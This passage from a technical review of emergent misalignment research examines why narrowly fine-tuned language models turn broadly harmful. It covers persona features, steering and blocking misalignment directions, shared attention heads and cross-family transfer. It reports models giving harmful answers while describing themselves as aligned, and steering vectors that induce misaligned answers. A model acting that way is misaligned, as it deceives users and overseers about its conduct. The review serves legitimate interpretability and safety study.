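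The steering rates count only settings that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The 62% rate in Gemma 3 is far above any rate from fine-tuning, but steering probably pushes one feature much harder than training does. The rate therefore shows how much misalignment the feature can cause, but not how much it contributes to ordinary misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of risers. These caused misalignment in 0.2% of answers or less on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features. They report this comparison for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, but not for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% rate.

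Adding or subtracting features also reduced misalignment, although the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. Subtracting the Megalomaniacal Declarations feature brought Gemma 2's misalignment rate below 1% in all three domains. Subtracting the jailbreak persona feature from Gemma 3 cut the medical model's rate from 35% to 5%, but the legal model's only from 25% to 16%. In Llama, adding a feature for claims about the assistant's role, whose activation had fallen during training, cut the medical model's rate from 23% to 2%. This result agrees with OpenAI's account of protective features.

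To see where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web pages through the models and looked at the 1,000 pages that most activated each of 23 features. Many were about villains, including fan pages on fictional characters, or about domination and abuse. Sarcasm features responded to mocking prose on many topics. The models' developers have not published their training data, so the web pages stand in for it, and a strong response to a page doesn't show that the model learned the feature from similar pages.

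Fine-tuning on the pages did not produce coherent misalignment, even after they were tidied into questions and answers. But training Gemma 3 on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration raised misalignment to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random pages. The subject matter evidently contributes, but only when presented in model-written answers. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style is responsible.

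### Do similar names mean the same feature?

GPT-4o has a "toxic persona" feature and Gemma 3 has a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature. The two features' coordinates have no common meaning, so calling them the same feature can only mean that they activate on the same texts and have the same effects.

The feature names are weak evidence of a resemblance between models. Language models wrote most of the labels for features in open-weight models, using a few example texts. When choosing which features to steer, Vetter and colleagues favoured labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm, partly because earlier studies had found similar features. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from their selection. The autoencoders also differ in size, layer and training data, so one feature in a small autoencoder may correspond to several in a larger one.

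The strongest features don't have especially similar labels. Even the two Gemma models differ, and Gemma 2's three strongest features produced different answers to the same prompt, from godlike boasting to lectures on gender roles. The better candidates for recurrence have weaker effects. All four models have a sarcasm or parody feature that causes misalignment, at rates between 9 and 11%, and GPT-4o has several. Jailbreak features also cause misalignment in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen, but none of the seven effective features in Gemma 2 has that label.

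Vetter and colleagues also exchanged training data between models. Gemma 2 became misaligned when they trained it on pairs inspired by the pages that activate Gemma 3's jailbreak persona, and Gemma 3 became misaligned when they trained it on pairs inspired by the pages that activate one of Gemma 2's features. At the two higher learning rates, the jailbreak pages caused more misalignment in both models, even though the other pages were selected using Gemma 2's own feature. A simpler explanation than matching features in the two models is that the jailbreak pages inspired more harmful examples, which would affect any model.

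A direct test would run the same texts through two models and check whether the activations of proposed matching features correlate more strongly with each other than with those of any other feature. The texts should include cases that separate the possible meanings, such as a villain's speech in a novel, a news report of a massacre and a jailbreak with a cheerful character. Vetter and colleagues have much of the data for this, since they ran the same web pages through all four models, but they compare features by theme and topic. The threshold for a match would need to be realistic, because matched features correlated only loosely even in McCann's copies of one small model. A modest correlation between Gemma and Llama could be meaningful, but only if unrelated features correlate much less. Even a close match would only be evidence that the models share a readout, and more work would be needed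 to test for a common mechanism.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of matching labels. They choose a trait, such as evil, and prompt the model both to show it and to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two conditions. They found that the further fine-tuning moves a model along this vector, the more strongly the model shows the trait. Because the trait is defined the same way for each model, results are easier to compare than with autoencoder labels. But each model still gets its own vector, and success in several models doesn't show that the vectors correspond.

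### Harmful answers with an aligned self-description

The word "persona" suggests a character whose answers, preferences and self-description fit together. Li and colleagues doubt that harmful fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona, and two other 2026 studies question whether such fine-tuning produces one coherent character.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after being made misaligned and less harmful after being realigned. In April 2026, Weckauff and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions don't always match their behaviour. Given two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, the medical, financial and sports versions of Qwen2.5-32B identified with the misaligned one, and the paper calls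 these "coherent" personas. The legal, security and insecure-code versions identified with the aligned one and are called "inverted" personas.

Better behaviour in the inverted group doesn't explain the difference. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model each of 350 questions ten times and had a judge model rate the answers. The security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of the questions, compared with 87 to 93% in the coherent group. Only the insecure-code model was lower, at 65%. Asked to rate their own alignment from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models scored themselves 0.28 to 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. So their self-description had shifted, but not far enough for them to identify with the misaligned system.

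In another test, each model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. If the model's answer was harmful, the alternative was harmless, and vice versa. The financial model chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model chose its own only 14% of the time. When its own answer was harmless, the insecure-code model chose it 97% of the time. A model could get these scores by always choosing the harmful or the harmless option, without recognising its own writing. The scores still show which kind of answer each model treats as typical of itself, and they agree with the first test.

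Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between datasets, though less sharply. The versions trained on the medical, financial and sports datasets identified with the misaligned system 76 to 95% of the time, and the other three identified with the aligned system 86 to 99% of the time. The split appears in two model families, which suggests that it depends on something in the training data, but Weckauff and colleagues don't know what.

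The researchers also compared two directions inside each Qwen model, one between harmful and harmless answers and one between misaligned and aligned self-ratings. The two were nearly perpendicular, which the researchers offer as a possible reason why a model's behaviour and self-description can disagree. This can't explain why they disagree only in some models, because the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the models where they agree. The answers and self-ratings also came from very different tasks, which alone could make the directions differ.

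Vetter and colleagues also used the legal and security datasets, which raised much the same jailbreak and sarcasm features as the medical data. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature ranked 87th among the features that rose after fine-tuning on legal advice, 92nd for security and 120th for medical data. If Gemma 3 describes itself as the Qwen and Llama models do, the feature rises whether or not the model describes itself as misaligned. "Persona" would then be a fair name for the texts that activate the feature, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole fine-tuned model. Nobody has yet measured both the features and the self-descriptions in the same models.

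### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training may damage a model's ability to play characters, in addition to any shift towards a darker character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. As each character, it answered 30 questions from a standard questionnaire on moral values, ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

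After insecure-code training, the answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o's share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure-code training. The same character also answered the same question less consistently. Across the four models, the spread of repeated answers grew on average roughly fourfold after insecure code and two and a half times after secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind, and the rest from the harmful content.

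General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the extra effect. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format. The evidence is weaker for training data other than code. Two Qwen models answered less consistently after training on the medical, financial and sports data than after training on good medical advice. However, the characters' average answers moved only 4 to 16% further apart, and several of these increases were small relative to their uncertainty.

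For internal evidence, Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the ratio is $k$. Moving every character the same distance towards a villain would leave it unchanged, so a fall means that something else has happened. At the final layer, it was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a change 7 percentage points more negative than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a point.

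The effect is small and comes from one training run of each kind. Both runs also made Qwen3 much less coherent. Its coherence score on open questions fell from 99 to 51 after training on insecure code and to 46 after training on secure code, the control. Because the control was slightly less coherent than the insecure-code model, incoherence alone doesn't explain the difference, but gentler training would make a better test.

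Costa and Vicente also had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a gang enforcer and a cult leader's lieutenant. These characters rated care and fairness low, while the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both high. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that the training did not simply select a toxic character. The ratings do count against an openly cruel character, but a character that does harm while professing good values would give the same ratings, and Weckauff and colleagues found that insecure-code models describe themselves as aligned.

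They suggest that the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o could reflect a failure to keep characters distinct rather than a villain that training selected. The steering results make this unlikely for the feature itself, because adding it to the original GPT-4o, which had no harmful training, was enough to produce a recognisable villain. The feature also activates on villains in ordinary text. This kind of collapse could still plausibly explain what else goes wrong in the fine-tuned models, especially those trained on code, where the villain feature may be only one of several changes.

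## What produces the common direction inside one base model

The medical, financial and sports fine-tunes of a Qwen2.5 model may share a misalignment direction because it was already in the model they all start from, and harmful training only made it stronger. If so, researchers should be able to find a similar direction before any harmful training. In July 2026, Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

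### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf had the unmodified model answer questions under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The model then read each answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and harmful, and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful and helpful. The answer is the same both times, so any difference between the activations comes from the description of the speaker. Directions built from separate harmful and harmless responses can also reflect differences in the responses' wording.

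Nadaf did this in four domains, which were medicine, finance, sports and code. Each domain had 12 questions, measured at 24 middle layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. Nadaf reduced these to the four perpendicular directions that best captured them. Mixtures of those four directions form a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

To compare two domains, put the four directions of each into the columns of the matrices $U_a$ and $U_b$. The overlap of the two subspaces is

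$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of directions, divided by four. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or 0.00078. The six pairs of domains averaged 0.513 and differed little, so a reckless speaker changes the activations in much the same way whether the answer concerns medicine or code.

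The comparison with 0.00078 overstates how unusual this overlap is. When Nadaf repeated the procedure, the overlap was 0.801 for descriptions of writing style, such as formal and casual, and 0.455 for descriptions of topic. Many contrasts between system prompts would probably produce a large overlap across domains.

Comparing the persona subspace with the style and topic subspaces is more informative. Nadaf combined the four domains into a single eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped with the style subspace by 0.182 and with the topic subspace by 0.097, so most of it lies outside both. The model seems to associate recklessness with a slightly different way of writing, but the contrast between reckless and careful speakers is mostly about something other than style.

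The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but chat training might have created or sharpened it, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through chat training. Drake and Eberstadt tested an earlier stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, before chat training, and a classifier for the misalignment direction scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a related direction exists before chat training. They point out that pretraining data may now include text from aligned models, so the direction might not come from human writing alone.

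### Blocking the subspace and adding it

Nadaf next fine-tuned copies of the model on risky financial advice while blocking the persona subspace. The block removed the subspace from every token's activations at three of the 48 layers throughout training, and Nadaf turned it off before testing the copies. The table compares this block with other interventions on the same subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | With a random subspace or vector |
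|---|---|---|---|
| Block it in the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove it from the activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Block it in the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | not run |
| Keep only the part of the weight gradient inside it | 11.5% | 26.7% | not run |
| Add its main direction to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

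Across three training runs, none of the blocked model's 2,100 answers were misaligned, and its coherence score rose from 86 to 96. Blocking also worked with the extreme sports data, and a second pass through the financial data barely weakened the effect.

The random control is limited because it matches the persona subspace only in number of dimensions. A random four-dimensional subspace carries only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace carries much more. Blocking any subspace that the model uses heavily might disrupt what it learns. Blocking the style subspace instead would test this.

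A bigger problem is that the blocked model did not learn its task, which was to give bad financial advice. Without the block, 90% of the fine-tuned model's financial answers counted as bad advice, but with the block in place during training, none did. Nadaf used the same alignment score to measure bad financial advice and broad misalignment, so the two results aren't independent. Anything that raises the score on every question will lower both measured rates.

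The result has several possible explanations. The subspace might represent misalignment or something wider, such as the model's ability to portray a bad character at all. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two. The second resembles Costa and Vicente's proposal that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play characters, although here the block would cause the damage. A third possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice only while the activations were blocked, and stopped when they were restored for testing. Testing the model with the block still in place would show whether this happened.

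Drake and Eberstadt got a more selective result with insecure code. They trained a low-rank adapter for Qwen2.5-32B while removing one misalignment direction from a band of late layers. This cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, close to the 10.4% in the random control. This is only one training run, and the rates are low, but it shows that blocking a misalignment direction doesn't have to destroy the narrow task. Nadaf's task may have been harder to preserve because giving reckless financial advice already involves acting like a reckless speaker.

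Adding the subspace's main direction to the untouched model was enough to produce misaligned answers, without any harmful training. As the added vector got longer, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. The 45.4% rate came from a vector 30% as long as a typical activation at each of three layers, and 98% of the answers were still coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. When the vector was 50% as long as a typical activation, only 5% of the answers were coherent. Under a counting convention that Nadaf used elsewhere, the generations that gave the 45.4% rate give 58.3% instead.

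Removing the subspace after training had a much smaller effect, preventing only about a third of the misaligned answers, so the trained model may have other ways to produce them. However, Nadaf removed the subspace at only three layers, and the number of layers matters. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the medical model's own direction in its most responsive layers, about 10% of answers remained misaligned. Ablating it at every layer lowered that to 3.1% but also reduced coherence. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had seen a similar difference between ablating one layer and all of them.

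### Moving the direction between versions of one model

Nadaf chose the reckless and careful descriptions, so the resulting subspace may differ from what harmful training strengthens. Drake and Eberstadt tested a direction that came from misaligned behaviour. They extracted it from a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to another version that shared only its pretraining with the first.

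With directions from three separate training runs, the receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a larger test of one direction, the rate was 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.38% for a direction related to sentiment. The effect is small but specific, and it appeared on all eight test questions. A fourth training run produced only one misaligned answer, too few to extract a direction, so the average excludes that run.

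The receiving model had not gone through the source model's fine-tuning, so the direction's effect doesn't depend on other changes from that training. But both models come from the same pretrained weights, so the direction could be transferred unchanged.

Drake and Eberstadt contradict themselves about which versions of the model become misaligned when the direction is added. They report in one place that adding it to a model without chat training mostly damages coherence, and in another that it does make such a model misaligned, while chat-trained versions resist misalignment. Their comparison with random directions remains valid, but their explanation for why the direction must be added to a different model from the one it came from does not.

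### Why blocking the weights did nothing

Nadaf tried two ways of blocking the persona subspace during training. Removing it from the activations prevented misalignment. The second experiment removed it from the weight gradient, which is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the training error. This deleted the part of the gradient that would train the model's output matrices to write along the subspace, but the model still became misaligned and learned its narrow task about as well as before.

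A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a component receives an internal signal $z$ and writes $Wz$ to the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, and changes elsewhere in the network turn $z$ into $z'$. Along a persona direction $u$, the component's output changes by

$$u^\top (W+\Delta W)z' - u^\top W z \;=\; u^\top W (z'-z) \;+\; u^\top \Delta W\, z'.$$

Nadaf's filter acts only on the second term, the new writing along $u$. If the original matrix $W$ can already write along $u$, the right change in its input will make the component write more strongly there. Training can therefore raise the projection onto a persona direction even if no matrix gains a new ability to write along it.

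The activation block avoids this gap because it deletes the persona component at those layers, wherever the component comes from. Later layers therefore can't use it, and strengthening it would not reduce the training loss.

This would also explain why separate fine-tunes converge. The three datasets may change a component's inputs in different ways, but the component's output still passes through the same matrix $W$. The common direction would then come from the original model's weights, and the training data would mainly affect how strongly the model uses it.

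The activation-block experiment used adapters on all seven types of weight matrix in each layer, while the gradient-filter experiment used them only on the two types that write to the residual stream, so Nadaf compares each with its own control. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that writes directly along the subspace, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, though the model also gave bad financial advice much less often.

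Nadaf cites a similar pattern in the experiments of Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who used an adapter that could write along only one direction. That direction was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. The adapter must therefore cause most of its misalignment through the rest of its output, which later layers turn into movement along the misalignment direction.

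Deleting the part of the weight change that lies along Nadaf's subspace after training, which is only 0.3% of the total, did not reduce misalignment either. In another test, Nadaf stopped the untouched model's output matrices at three layers from writing to the subspace. Steering the edited model towards misalignment took no more force than before, which makes sense if other layers write along the same directions.

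### Overlapping weight updates

Although the weight changes mostly avoid the persona subspace, they may still resemble one another. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Nadaf, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping low-dimensional subspaces of the weights. This overlap is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations are, but two updates can share a subspace and still change the weights differently within it.

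Nadaf used the published medical, financial and sports adapters to build an eight-dimensional subspace of the directions along which their updates write. A new fine-tune on financial advice had 17.1% of its update in this subspace, about a hundred times the chance level of 0.16%. One of the three original adapters was also trained on financial advice, so the new fine-tune wasn't a fully independent test.

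Blocking this subspace during training reduced the share of misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. A finer measure, based on the probabilities of fixed answers, fell 3.6 times as much as it did when Nadaf blocked a random subspace. The block also made the model much less able to portray bad characters on request. On prompts such as writing a villain's dialogue, its preference for staying in character over refusing fell by almost two thirds, while blocking a random subspace left it intact. The updates may therefore overlap because they all use mechanisms for writing harmful text, whether or not the model adopts it as its own behaviour.

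Nobody has measured how far this subspace overlaps with the persona subspace in the activations. Nadaf suggests, as an interpretation, that they are two aspects of one structure. A harmless fine-tune might also write along much the same directions.

### Three attention heads in three fine-tunes

Overlapping subspaces don't show which components produce the common direction. Haseeb and Tahir investigated this in October 2026 with their medical, financial and sports fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. They computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tune at layer 23 of 36. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and ranked the 368 heads in the earlier layers by how far this moved the original model's activation towards the misalignment direction.

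Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the lists had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand. The full rankings were less similar, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

Copying all five heads at once moved the original model about 22% of the way to the medical model's alignment with the direction. For the financial and sports models, the figures were 48% and 52%. The rest must come from other heads, the MLPs or interactions between components.

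To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers before | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
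| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. In each model, restoring the selected heads worked better than restoring any of the ten random sets, and it didn't reduce coherence. The effect is large in the financial and sports models but less certain in the medical one, where the advantage over random heads is 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). The answers came from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each in every condition, which is enough to show an effect on those prompts but not to estimate its size on prompts in general.

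Swapping heads between the fine-tuned models tests whether they do similar jobs. Haseeb and Tahir used only the three shared heads for this, and measured how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned response to a fixed aligned one. Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be that preference with the model's own heads, $S_{\text{orig}}$ with the original model's outputs in their place, and $S_{\text{swap}}$ with another fine-tune's outputs. The swap recovers the fraction

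$$\frac{S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{orig}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{orig}}}$$

of the heads' effect. A value of 1 means that the other model's heads work as well as the model's own. The six swaps averaged between 0.59 and 1.19, and the lowest value came from putting the medical model's outputs into the financial model.

The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least for this measure. However, the medical model wrote all the test responses, and the swaps used the same nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also have a harmless medical fine-tune, and swapping in its outputs would show whether the source model has to be misaligned. All three models used the same random seed, so the experiments don't show how much the top five would vary between two runs on the same data.

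This is the closest evidence so far to a common mechanism within one base model, because it identifies the same components in several fine-tunes and shows that they affect behaviour. The experiments don't show what the heads respond to. They also can't distinguish whether a head's output changed because training altered its own weights or because it altered the input from earlier layers. If the input is the cause, the heads may be working as they did in the original model, which would fit Nadaf's failure to prevent misalignment by restricting the weights.

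### Why training strengthens the direction

Training can reuse a pre-existing direction, but the direction's existence doesn't explain why it would. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, offers an explanation. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models learn the broad solution because the optimiser can reach it more easily than the narrow one.

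Drake and Eberstadt tested a version of this idea by steering the original Qwen2.5-32B along its misalignment direction and measuring the change in its error on insecure code. Steering reduced the error, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit is unrelated to security flaws.

Misalignment also became less frequent as the size of the adapter increased. After training on insecure code, a model with a rank 1 adapter gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a larger adapter can learn a solution specific to the coding task, while a small one lacks the capacity and instead strengthens a direction that already helps a little. Consistent with this, steering a fully fine-tuned model along the direction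 barely changed its error.

This account doesn't extend easily to other cases. The adapters for the 7B and 14B models showed no such peak at low rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused misalignment in over 20% of answers, even though full fine-tuning has the greatest capacity. Drake and Eberstadt propose that medical advice is closer to broad misalignment to begin with, but when they measured distance directly, they could only weakly distinguish medical advice from code.

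Steering a 7B model away from its misalignment direction throughout full fine-tuning on the medical data unexpectedly raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50% on average, with an increase in all three training runs. Steering along random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

The difference between steering and blocking explains the apparent conflict with Nadaf's result. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, $\alpha u$, which training can cancel by changing the weights to add $\alpha u$ back. When the steering stops, the added $\alpha u$ remains and pushes the model towards misalignment. Blocking removes the whole component along $u$, however large it is, so adding more along $u$ during training has no effect. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already found that steering in the other direction, by adding a trait's vector during training, kept the model from acquiring the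 trait.

The increase is good evidence that medical training uses the misalignment direction, because random directions did not cause it. But the direction isn't enough to install the behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model towards misalignment while training it on insecure code, it became no more misaligned than with steering in a random direction. This was a single run, and the model rarely becomes misaligned from code.

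### What the shared starting point explains

All these findings could follow from the fact that the fine-tunes begin at the same point. Call the original weights $\theta_0$. If training changes them only slightly, the total change from a dataset $D$ is roughly

$$\Delta\theta_D \approx -\eta \sum_{t\in D} \nabla L_t(\theta_0),$$

where $L_t$ is the error on example $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The activation on a new prompt $x$ then changes by

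$$\Delta h_D(x) \approx J_{\theta_0}(x)\,\Delta\theta_D,$$

where $J_{\theta_0}(x)$ describes how that activation responds to each weight. Both the gradients and the responses belong to the original model. Two datasets of careless advice are likely to produce similar gradients, and the original model will turn those into similar changes in activations. It will also route them through the same heads. The fine-tunes can therefore agree closely even though each contains only a small adjustment to machinery that they all inherited.

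Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so this is only an approximation, but one of Nadaf's experiments supports it. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect the model's preference for misaligned answers on each test prompt. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes Nadaf measured during training, up to 375 steps later. Predictions for insecure code worked almost as well for the educational version of the same code, and vice versa. Which prompts are affected most seems to depend more on the original model than on the dataset.

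Nadaf found an agreement of 0.90 between the three published fine-tunes, against a chance level of 0.11 from adapters with random weights. Because those adapters have learned nothing, the comparison shows that training on advice shifts the activations consistently, but not that misalignment causes the consistency. Three harmless fine-tunes on advice would be a better control.

Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that this control could matter a great deal. Training on a mixture of four harmful datasets raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 units on average, and training on a harmless mixture raised it by 115. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained on the harmful mixture gave misaligned ones 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those trained on the harmless mixture. Most of the rise in log-probability was therefore common to both kinds of training,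 although only the harmful kind made misaligned answers common.

The shared starting point also limits how far these results apply to other families. All four main experiments, on the persona subspace, the transplant, the shared heads and steering during training, used Qwen2.5 models. The models from 3B to 32B have separate weights, so similar results across sizes show that comparable methods work in several models from one developer. They don't show that a head in the 3B model has a counterpart in the 14B model, and a head's layer and number don't identify a corresponding head in Llama or Gemma. Even within one base model, training on advice and training on code don't converge on the same direction.

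A model from another family has its own weights, gradients and responses, so the argument gives no reason to expect its misalignment direction to match Qwen's. The directions might still match if models learn about reckless people in similar ways from similar pretraining text, but testing this requires a map between the two models' activations. The comparison also requires the other model to become misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it wrote insecure code about 21% of the time but gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 10% and 0.5% for the control.

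## Carrying a direction from one model family to another

A misalignment direction from Qwen must be mapped into Gemma's activation space before it can be used there. Researchers usually do this with a linear map, which they fit by running both models on the same texts. In the thirteen-model study of refusal, each vector was used only in the model it came from. If a mapped vector changes another family's behaviour as expected, and unrelated vectors do not, the two models have more in common than the fact that the same procedure works in both.

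### Fitting the map

Choose one layer in each model and run both models on the same $n$ texts. Different families split text into different tokens, so researchers usually compare activations at the last token of each text. Put the source model's activations into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target model's into the rows of $Y$, and subtract the average row from each. Ridge regression then finds the matrix

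$$W = \arg\min_W \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

The first term is the error in predicting the target's activations from the source's. The second keeps the entries of $W$ small, which matters because $W$ has millions of entries and there are often fewer texts than dimensions. A direction, written as a row vector, passes through the map as

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{source}}W.$$

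The averages cancel because a direction is a difference between activations. The models can have different widths, since $W$ has one row for each source dimension and one column for each target dimension.

The penalty $\lambda$ also shrinks the map, most strongly along directions in which the source activations vary little. If the activations have a total squared spread of $s$ along one of their main axes, the map keeps only the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the true relation along that axis. A direction in which the activations hardly vary across the texts therefore maps to nearly zero in the target model, even if the two models correspond perfectly there.

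### Four families fine-tuned on insecure code

In June 2026, Syed tried carrying misalignment directions from one model family to another. Syed trained an adapter for each of four small chat models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on about 6,000 insecure-code examples. The settings were the same except that Gemma's training sequences were shorter. Each model's direction is its average final-layer activation with the adapter on minus the average with it off, measured at the last token of each of 115 prompts.

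Projection onto this direction separated the two sets of activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four models, or about one error in 230. But the two sets come from a tuned and an untuned model reading the same prompts, not from misaligned and aligned answers, so any consistent effect of fine-tuning would separate them. To rule this out, Syed trained another Qwen adapter on secure code and got 50% accuracy and an effect size of zero. That supports a link to the insecure content, but the zero is odd because training on any code normally moves the activations somewhat, and Costa and Vicente found that secure code changed their models a good deal.

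Syed uses a pattern-matching script to count how many answers to mostly non-coding prompts contain code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming. Each original model gave 4 such answers out of 115, and the fine-tuned models gave between 43 and 76. The script would count a harmless snippet of Python but not an answer that recommended violence in plain prose, so it measures how often a model produces code rather than whether the model has harmful intent.

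Subtracting a model's own direction cut the number of stray-code answers by 38 in Qwen, 51 in Llama, 21 in Gemma and 38 in Ministral. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal vectors of the same length changed the count by two at most. In Gemma, one of four random vectors had at least half the effect of the model's own direction. Unlike refusal directions, which work both when added and when subtracted, these directions had little effect when added to the original models. The count rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the others.

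The location of the intervention may explain some of this. Syed describes changing the activation at the last prompt token in the final layer. No later layer or token uses that activation, so the change can affect only the first token of the answer. Steering there could still prevent an answer from opening with code, but that would provide little evidence about a broader disposition.

Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models, which gave twelve ordered pairs. Six of the mapped directions reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46, and the other six reduced it by at most one. The table shows the six that worked, with the controls that had at least half the effect of the mapped direction. The "wrong" control is a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model.

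| Source and target | Stray-code answers before | After subtracting the mapped direction | Controls with at least half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | random, orthogonal, wrong |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | random, wrong |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | random, orthogonal |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | random, orthogonal, wrong |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | random, orthogonal, wrong |
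| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | random, orthogonal, wrong |

The last reduction, of 13 answers, is barely larger than the difference of 11 between two unsteered runs of the same Llama model, which gave 72 and 83 stray-code answers.

### Why the controls defeat the inference

The mapped vector reduces stray code in the target model, but this alone doesn't show that it points along the target's own misalignment direction, or that the two models share a feature. In all six pairs, a random vector had at least half the effect, even though a random vector in a space of more than a thousand dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Researchers would therefore expect a large reduction even if the mapped vector pointed elsewhere.

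Random vectors barely affected Llama when Syed tested Llama's own direction, but they had large effects on Llama in the tests of directions mapped from other models. Syed matched each random vector's length to that of the direction being tested, so the mapped directions may have been longer. The pattern of successes fits this explanation. By Syed's measure, fine-tuning shifted activations most in Gemma, then in Qwen, Ministral and Llama. Directions from Gemma worked in three of the other models, those from Qwen in two, those from Ministral in one and those from Llama in none. Syed interprets this pattern as a division into "donor" and "receiver" families, but a comparison of vector lengths should come first.

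The mapped directions also separated tuned from untuned activations in the target model fairly well, with accuracies of 72 to 93% in eleven of the twelve pairs and 23% in the other, Qwen to Gemma. The 95% intervals for all three directions mapped into Gemma run from 20% or lower to 97%. Intervals this wide could arise if fine-tuning moved Gemma's activations so far that almost any direction separates the two sets, and chance determines which set scores higher.

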